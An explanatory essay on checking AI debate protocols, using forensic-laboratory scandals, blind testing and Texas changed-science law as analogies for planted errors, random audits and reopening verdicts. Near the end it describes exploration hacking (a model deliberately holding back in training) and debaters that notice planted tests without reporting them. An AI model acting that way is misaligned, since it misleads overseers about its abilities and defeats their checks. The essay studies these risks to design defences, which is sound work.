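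The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step would require roughly 20 million ratings, even when the answer depends only mildly on those judgments. A practical version would have to use far fewer ratings and give up some of the guarantee.

The stronger assumption is that somebody can write out the whole argument in a form people could check. This assumption rules out obfuscation, but also much of what would make a very capable AI useful. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that is short in an AI's terms can be so long in human terms that the AI could never finish writing it. A doctor who recognises a disease at once would have similar trouble reducing the diagnosis to steps a juror could verify.

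### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate method meant to allow long arguments without requiring the opponent to find the faulty step. One debater, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true.

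1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that it is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Software works out what these new probabilities imply about the larger claim. If they differ from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction that the prover predicted, the prover gains points. If they differ in the other direction, it loses points.
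5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats.
6. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

For example, the estimator gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's figures for the smaller claims imply 70%, the prover gains in proportion to the 30-point difference.

The false argument described earlier has 100 steps, and for simplicity the prover now presents them all at once. The estimator assigns probabilities on the basis that exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be it. Each step is therefore 99% likely to be true, yet the argument as a whole is certainly false. (The earlier figure of 37% assumed that the steps were independent.) To score points, the prover must find a step where 99% is misleading. If it picks one at random and says that 99% is too low,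 it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. Because neither side can locate the error, the prover can't gain points by having hidden it.

The estimator could use the same figures against a sound argument with 100 steps. An honest prover would then gain only 0.01 whichever step it picked, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. The scores would barely distinguish the sound argument from the false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts cannot cause a large error in the whole. If each part's chance of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's chance of being wrong must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

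A chain of 100 steps in which any mistake is fatal has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step can make the conclusion certain to be false. Suppose instead that eight of 12 studies find that a drug works. Two of those eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That could happen every time if each had a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. Unlike this kind of evidence, a mathematical proof can't tolerate a few mistakes, so the researchers suggest having debaters write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

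An unstable argument leads the protocol to reject some true claims, but it doesn't help false claims get accepted. The proof shows that even when the argument is unstable, an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can keep a dishonest prover's average score low. This result depends on having few smaller claims in each round, because the proven limit on the estimator's work includes a factor that is 64 for two claims but about 69 billion for twelve.

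The guarantee also applies to average scores over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting its figures against the true answers, which a developer would not have. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but a developer would still have to find one through training. The first version of the main theorem had a mistake in its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and became coauthors on the July 2026 revision.

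Developers may also be able to do without an opponent when a result is stable, meaning that it would stay the same if a small share of the answers it relies on were wrong. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether real debates will have two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, and show how a judge can instead verify a stable result from a single untrusted AI. The basic idea is spot-checking. If an argument fails only when at least 10% of its many steps are wrong, checking 44 steps at random gives about a 99% chance of finding an error in an argument that fails. Their protocols are more complicated because the AI must also prove that it combined the answers correctly. They have another method for data with a suitable mathematical structure, but efficient checking of this kind is impossible for some computations in which every answer matters.

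None of these protocols corrects a false belief that the human raters share. In the caffeine example, the debater wins by predicting how many people will call the study flawed, whether or not those people are right. A panel of fire investigators from 1991 would have endorsed the false belief that cracked glass meant arson.

### Knowledge that an expert cannot lay out

Some expert opinions have too few visible steps to check. The FBI required no minimum number of matching points when it compared Mayfield's print with the one on the bag. Its examiners used their training and experience to judge both the quality and the quantity of the agreement. A defence lawyer could ask which features matched, but could not retrace how an examiner had learned that such a combination was enough.

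Experience can give experts real knowledge that they cannot fully explain. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layperson step by step. A physicist who has seen hundreds of similar problems may sense that one approach to a new problem will go wrong. Asked to defend that judgment, the physicist may give an explanation that had little to do with reaching it. AI models also learn from many examples, and the explanation they give a judge may likewise differ from the process that produced the answer.

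A dishonest debater can appeal to experience that nobody can inspect, or demand that an honest opponent justify a sound intuition in a hundred steps and then attack the weakest one. A judge who always insists on explicit reasons will reject some true answers, but if the judge accepts experience as a reason, they have no way to tell a skilled examiner from an overconfident one.

It matters more whether the experience included learning from mistakes. Doctors who see how their patients fare can find out that a diagnosis was wrong. The fire investigators in Willingham's case seldom had that chance, because a conviction seemed to confirm their opinion and nobody rebuilt the house to see how it would burn.

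## Testing the contest and reopening its decisions

Few of the errors described so far came to light at a trial. DNA laboratories found many of them years later, Spanish police corrected the FBI's fingerprint match, and investigators in Florida learned about burn patterns by setting fire to a condemned house. In each case, the answer did not depend on which side had argued better. These checks were often possible only by luck, because a swab had survived in storage or a second police force was working on the same print. Some laboratories and legislatures have since tried to make them routine.

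### Two Massachusetts chemists

Annie Dookhan began testing suspected drugs at the Hinton state laboratory in Boston in November 2003, according to a court summary published by Leagle. She later admitted that she had identified some samples just by looking at them, and had occasionally turned a negative sample into a positive one. The 2009 ruling in *Melendez-Diaz*, which concerned certificates from the same laboratory, gave defendants a right to question its chemists. But a lawyer who asked Dookhan how she had tested a sample could check her answer only if somebody tested the sample again.

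Her colleagues, who could see more, complained about her repeatedly, but supervisors told them that her actions were not their concern, according to GBH (2014). In June 2011 an evidence officer noticed that the laboratory's computer did not show some samples as assigned to the chemist named on their control cards. The Press Herald reports that health officials then conducted only a narrow investigation, and that the extent of the misconduct emerged after the state police took over the laboratory months later.

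Defence groups asked the state's highest court to throw out all the affected convictions together. In January 2017, the court instead ordered prosecutors to review their cases and list those they would drop (Gants, 2017). They dropped nearly all of them, and the court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions that year, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General.

Sonja Farak worked at the state's other drug laboratory, in Amherst. She stole samples and used the drugs herself, along with the laboratory's standards, the known drugs that chemists compare with unknown ones. Police arrested her in January 2013 after a colleague found that samples were missing. Prosecutors at first treated her drug use as recent, but the ACLU of Massachusetts (2017) told the court that her misconduct had lasted nearly a decade.

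The defence lawyer Luke Ryan helped establish this. In November 2014 he found evidence about Farak that the attorney general's office had withheld, according to a collection of case documents published by Musgrave. The following April the state's highest court called for a thorough inquiry into the timing and scope of her misconduct. Ryan's discovery was a success for adversarial procedure, but it came nearly two years after her arrest, and only after he had gained access to the files.

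In 2018 the court dismissed thousands of convictions from the Amherst laboratory. Criminal Legal News' *Massachusetts Supreme Court Tosses Thousands of Drug Cases After Lab Tech Scandal* lists which cases it covered:

- every case in which Farak had signed the certificate
- every methamphetamine case tested while she worked there
- every case tested from 2009 until her arrest, whoever had signed.

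The last two groups include work by chemists who had done nothing wrong, because tampering with shared standards can spoil other people's results.

A planted sample of harmless white powder might have exposed Dookhan much earlier. Most powders that police send to a drug laboratory contain drugs, so a chemist who guesses will usually be right, and retesting a few ordinary samples may reveal little. If Dookhan had received one harmless sample every month and had a 50% chance (an invented rate) of wrongly reporting drugs in each, her chance of getting through a year without a mistake would have been 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000.

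### Mock cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center has planted test samples in its own work since September 2015. The centre replaced the police laboratory that mishandled the DNA in Josiah Sutton's case, and it operates independently of the police. Accredited laboratories have to test their analysts, but the analysts usually know when they are being tested. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 study in which laboratories made more false positives and more false negatives on samples they did not recognise as tests.

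A Quality Division separate from the analysts creates the mock cases. Its staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, pick a street address from a map and create a case number in the police records system. For a drink-driving case, they put blood with a known alcohol level into a standard police kit. For a firearms case, somebody fires guns that the police had planned to destroy. Staff volunteers supply fingerprints, and the local database holds their prints under false names. The request carries the name of a real police officer who knows about the test, so an analyst who calls with a question won't discover it. The target is for mock cases to make up about 5% of each section's workload.

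Analysts still recognised 51 of the first 901 completed mock cases. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so Quality Division staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. One examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The centre needs to know which mock cases are unconvincing, so it gives analysts a gift card for spotting one and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess.

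By the end of 2018, the laboratory had rated all 901 results satisfactory. Its true error rate could still have been above zero, especially in sections with few tests. The last column below gives the error rate at which a section would have a 5% chance of completing all its tests without a mistake.

| Section | Mock cases completed | Error rate the results can't rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicology | 381 | 0.8% |
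| Seized drugs | 284 | 1.0% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 2.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 11% |
| Forensic biology, including DNA | 16 | 17% |

Work rated "satisfactory" can also include some failures. In one drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request to check the packaging for fingerprints. The laboratory added another check to its procedure, but the case did not count as an error. The expected answer can be wrong too. An analyst once reported methamphetamine in a sample that should have contained only cocaine, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample.

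Later results for firearms depend heavily on how an error is defined. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases completed by June 2021, including 529 comparisons for which the laboratory knew whether the items came from the same gun.

| Truth | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 (69%) | 119 (31%) | 0 |
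| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 37 (26%) | 106 (74%) | 0 |

Examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But a laboratory that called every comparison inconclusive would have the same record. Neuman and colleagues reply that "inconclusive" is the right answer when the marks are too poor, and that they deliberately chose difficult items. They also warn that the rate in real cases may differ. Still, only about a quarter of these comparisons would have cleared a suspect whose gun had not fired the bullet.

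Examiners were also 2.4 times as likely to report an inconclusive result when the guns were different (74%) as when they were the same (31%). If that held in real casework, an inconclusive report would be mild evidence for the defence. But a jury would probably take it as neutral, or even as a sign that the examiner had nearly found a match.

The programme costs less than one might expect. Blood samples for toxicology cost about $29,000 in 2018, but supplies for most other sections cost a few hundred dollars at most. Hundl and colleagues think a laboratory needs at least two full-time staff to run such a programme. It also needs cooperation from the police and case managers who act as intermediaries between the police and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* warns that smaller laboratories without a quality division would have trouble copying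 Houston's programme.

Blind testing covers the laboratory's work up to its report, so it would miss an analyst who exaggerates in court. It also requires somebody who knows the right answer. A laboratory can buy blood with a known alcohol level, but nobody can ethically injure infants to create test cases with a known cause. For disputes like the one over shaken baby syndrome, courts must be able to revisit a verdict when research changes how the evidence is understood.

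### The Texas law on changed science

In 2011 Texas's highest criminal court refused to overturn Neal Robbins's conviction. A jury had convicted him after a medical examiner testified that a child had died of asphyxiation, but the medical examiner's office had since changed the cause of death to "undetermined". The court held that this change did not prove the original testimony false. Three judges dissented and said the legal system needed a way to deal with changed science.

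In 2013 the Texas legislature enacted Article 11.073 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which lets a prisoner seek a new trial by presenting scientific evidence that was unavailable at the original trial or that contradicts what the prosecution relied on. The prisoner must show that, more likely than not, the jury would not have convicted if it had heard this evidence. Robbins applied again on the same facts and won a new trial. A 2015 amendment confirmed that the law also applies when the prosecution's expert changes his or her mind.

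The law was the first of its kind in the United States, and several states followed. A US Supreme Court text quoted by the University of Houston Law Center cites Texas and California as examples of how "targeted legislative reform" can help courts deal with discredited evidence.

Relief has been uncommon, though. The Texas Defender Service (2026), a nonprofit that represents prisoners facing execution, counted 91 applications the court had decided by February 2026.

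| Applicants | Decided | Granted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentenced to death | 35 | 0 |
| Other sentences | 56 | 17 (30%) |
| All | 91 | 17 (19%) |

These figures come from an advocacy group's brief supporting a death-row prisoner. The Texas Tribune (2024) notes that they omit four successful applications whose records the courts had expunged. A low success rate does not by itself prove that the court is too strict, because some applications were probably weak. The difference between types of evidence is more informative. Through 2023, the court granted 11 of the 32 applications that included a DNA claim (34%), but only four of the other 42 (10%). DNA analysis is seldom the science that has changed most, but it can show directly that somebody else committed the crime.

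### Why appeal courts seldom gave relief

At least 37 of the 91 applications failed on procedural rules before the court considered the science. One rule bars prisoners who have applied before from raising a point they could have raised earlier. It mostly affects people sentenced to death, because most of them have already filed an application. Prisoners with other sentences have no right to a lawyer at this stage, and the Texas Defender Service found that those without one almost never had a realistic chance of success.

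The court also appears to expect more proof than the law requires. According to the Texas Defender Service, ten of the first 15 successful applicants either won on a separate claim of innocence or had evidence pointing to innocence. A prisoner who can show only that the prosecution's science was worthless may have no way to prove what happened, as in the Willingham case.

Even when the science has clearly failed, judges can decide that the failure did not affect the verdict. In Areli Escobar's case, the trial court wrote more than 80 pages of findings about unreliable DNA and fingerprint evidence and recommended relief, and the district attorney agreed. The appeals court denied it because Escobar had not shown that the faulty DNA evidence was likely to have affected the jury, which judges can seldom tell from a transcript.

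Some of this caution is reasonable. Witnesses die and memories fade, so a retrial after 20 years may be less accurate than the first trial in every respect except the science. But Elsa Alcala, who sat on the Texas court until 2018, told the Texas Tribune that judges were also reluctant to undo so many convictions. Most of her colleagues were former prosecutors, and she thought judges who believed the system worked well were much less inclined to grant relief.

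### Robert Roberson's case

Robert Roberson's case has tested the Texas law for a decade. The appeals court halted his execution in 2016 so a trial court could examine new evidence about his daughter's death. His lawyers filed 302 pages arguing that she had died of natural and accidental causes, including severe pneumonia. The state replied in 17 pages that the science had changed less than they claimed. The trial court accepted the state's position, and the appeals court agreed in 2023.

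When the appeals court stopped Roberson's execution again in October 2025, it sent back only his claim under the changed-science law, according to TDCAA (2025), the state prosecutors' association. Judge Gina Parker dissented, arguing that his was "not a 'shaken baby' case" because the trial testimony about the girl's injuries pointed to a beating, the Texas Tribune's *Texas court blocks execution of death row inmate Robert Roberson* (2025) reports. The dispute is therefore partly about what the jury based its verdict on in 2003, and new research cannot settle that.

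In April 2026 the trial judge asked both sides to explain in writing how the Andrew Roark ruling applied. Roberson's lawyers did so in June and requested a one-day hearing, according to TCADP's *Seeking Justice for Robert Roberson* (2026). The state missed its deadline and asked for more time, as KTBB's *New development for death row inmate* reported.

On 4 December 2026, Roberson's lawyers told the court about a similar Texas prosecution that had collapsed in September. They were still trying to get a date for an evidentiary hearing, according to KTBB's *Roberson's lawyers push for new hearing*. Roberson remains on death row nearly 14 months after the court halted his execution.

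### The Texas Forensic Science Commission

A prisoner's application concerns one conviction, but a flawed method may have affected hundreds. In 2005 Texas set up a Forensic Science Commission to investigate complaints of error and misconduct in forensic work. The commission can examine a whole laboratory or method without waiting for a prisoner to file a valid application, but it cannot overturn a conviction.

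The Willingham case showed that a governor can disrupt the work of such a body. In 2009, days before the commission was due to hear from the fire scientist it had hired, Governor Rick Perry replaced its chairman and other members, and the new chairman cancelled the meeting. Perry had been governor when Texas executed Willingham. In 2011 the state's attorney general advised that the commission could not investigate evidence from before its creation. The commission still recommended better training for fire investigators and a review of old arson convictions.

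The commission has since become more active. In 2016 it recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite-mark comparisons until research supported them. Trial judges, ruling on one case at a time, had kept admitting them. Since 2019 the commission has also licensed forensic analysts, including Houston's firearms examiners.

### Planting errors in AI debates

Developers can build similar checks into AI debate before they rely on it. As the equivalent of mock cases, they can mix answers with known errors in among ordinary ones. They can then measure the catch rate, which is the share of these errors that the critic exposes and the judge then rejects. Exoneration records cannot provide this figure. Developers should also plant answers known to be correct, to measure how often the judge wrongly rejects them.

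Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine errors remain. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. Suppose a developer plants 100 errors and the debates expose 60 of them, along with 30 genuine errors that the developer then confirms. If genuine errors are as likely to be exposed as planted ones, those 30 are about 60% of the genuine errors, so there were about 50 in total and about 20 are still hidden. But if genuine errors are only half as likely to be exposed, there were about 100, and about 70 are still hidden.

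Houston's experience suggests that it takes work to make planted tests resemble real cases. An error inserted by a person or another model may be recognizable, much like neat handwriting on a police form. Before using a set of planted errors, a developer could ask a separate model to pick them out from ordinary answers. If it does much better than chance, the debaters might too. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the debaters can't, because a model could notice the difference and not report it.

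The developer should also keep planted errors out of the debaters' rewards. If 5% of the answers contain a planted error and 2% contain a genuine one, a critic rewarded for finding errors will learn mainly to recognise the planted ones. The team whose product is being tested should not plant the errors. For the same reason, Houston's Quality Division reports directly to senior management.

Developers should plant errors before deployment as well as during it. They can use these errors to test whether the critic has more knowledge than the judge, the gap that Elasky and colleagues found to matter. Because training changes a model, developers need to repeat the tests for each new version of the critic or judge.

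### Checking a random sample of verdicts

A developer also needs to know how many wrong answers get through in ordinary use, when nobody has planted errors. The simplest way is to pick accepted answers at random and check them by a slower and more expensive method. Several specialists might spend days on one answer, or a laboratory might run the experiment whose result the answer predicts.

Suppose the developer checks 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, each answer would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance that all 300 were right would be

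0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

A clean sample would then occur less than 5% of the time, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n clean checks show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

| Accepted answers checked, with no errors | True error rate is probably below |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

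Each extra decimal place requires ten times as much checking. If the sample of 300 contains one error, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit means little unless the checks catch the errors. If specialists notice only 80% of wrong answers, a sample of 300 in which they find no errors shows that the true error rate is below about 1.25%. A clean sample also shows almost nothing about errors that come from a false belief the specialists share with the debaters. The sample must also be random, because an analyst who chose which of her own cases to have retested would choose the good ones. It should be drawn after the debate ends, in a way that neither the debaters nor the judge can predict.

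A low error rate can include rare but serious errors. A system that gives a million answers could get up to 10,000 wrong and still meet the 1% limit. If it deceived its users once in every 100,000 answers, a sample of 300 would have about a 0.3% chance of including even one example. Developers would need to check the most consequential answers more often than the rest, and report those results separately so that they do not distort the overall rate.

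### Keeping records and reopening verdicts

The Massachusetts court could use chemist, drug and date to decide which convictions to dismiss because the records showed who had tested what and when. For each AI debate, a developer should likewise keep the question, the full transcript, the material each side could see and the versions of the debaters and judge. If somebody later discovers that one version of the judge accepts invented quotations, the developer can find every verdict from that version and rerun those debates.

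The Texas law has two features that AI debate should avoid. Prisoners must apply one at a time, and they may have to show what really happened even though the state has better access to the evidence. In AI debate, finding a flaw should trigger the review automatically, and a verdict should no longer stand once the reason for it fails, even if nobody has proved the opposite. Developers also need finality less than courts do, because a saved transcript stays complete and repeating a debate is easy compared with holding a retrial.

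The effects of a bad verdict are harder to correct once the developer has used it for training. The wrong answer may have earned a reward that changed the model, and deleting the verdict from the records will not undo that change. The developer may have to return to a copy of the model saved before the flaw appeared and repeat the training. That is possible only if someone kept the copy and knows when the flaw first appeared.

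### What such tests could support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) sketched one for a system trained by debate. In their example, an AI company uses the system for its own research, on tasks that would take a person about one to three weeks. One copy advises the developers but can't run programs, and another works in a data centre with no outside connection.

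Their argument makes four main claims. Planted errors and random checks would support some of them better than others.

| Claim | What tests could show | What they would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best | Whether the critic misses errors it should be able to find | Whether a debater is deliberately holding back |
| Debaters that play this well make few mistakes | The error rate on questions that people can check by costlier means | The error rate on questions nobody can check |
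| The error rate stays low during use | Whether the rate is rising over time | A sudden change on a kind of question that the sample missed |
| So few mistakes cannot cause serious harm | How common mistakes are | How much harm the mistakes could do together |

Ordinary testing is least able to fill the gap in the first claim. A model might avoid strong arguments during training so that training does not reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. One of their suggestions is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater doesn't start losing much more often, that is some evidence that it had not been holding back. But the result could be the same if the opponent was holding back, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

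The second claim depends on human judgments being good enough to reward correct answers, and on a debate method that defeats obfuscated arguments. Developers can test both by planting errors in cases where the correct answer is known. They could plant long arguments with a single hidden flaw and measure how often those arguments win. But tests on known cases cannot reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

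Random checks are most useful for the third claim. Buhl and colleagues propose that debates continue during use and that developers keep retraining the system on the results. Checking a fresh random sample every week would show whether this was working. It would also provide a measurement from outside the debate, which is needed because a judge that had learned to accept bad arguments would report no problems.

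For the fourth claim, a developer needs to know both the error rate and how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. If the system takes 10,000 actions and the error rate is below 1%, it could still take up to 100 bad ones. That may be acceptable if serious harm would require thousands of bad actions, but not if it would require three. Buhl and colleagues therefore limit their case to settings where a few mistakes do little damage, and they rely on the isolated data centre, which the developers reset after each task, to keep the damage small.

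Research papers that leave the data centre get a stricter check. The developers use a paper only if it passes every one of several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of approving a false paper, three debates would all approve it only once in a thousand cases. But if the debaters and judge approve it because they share a false belief, they will probably approve it every time, and the developers would have to plant papers with that kind of error to find out whether this happens.
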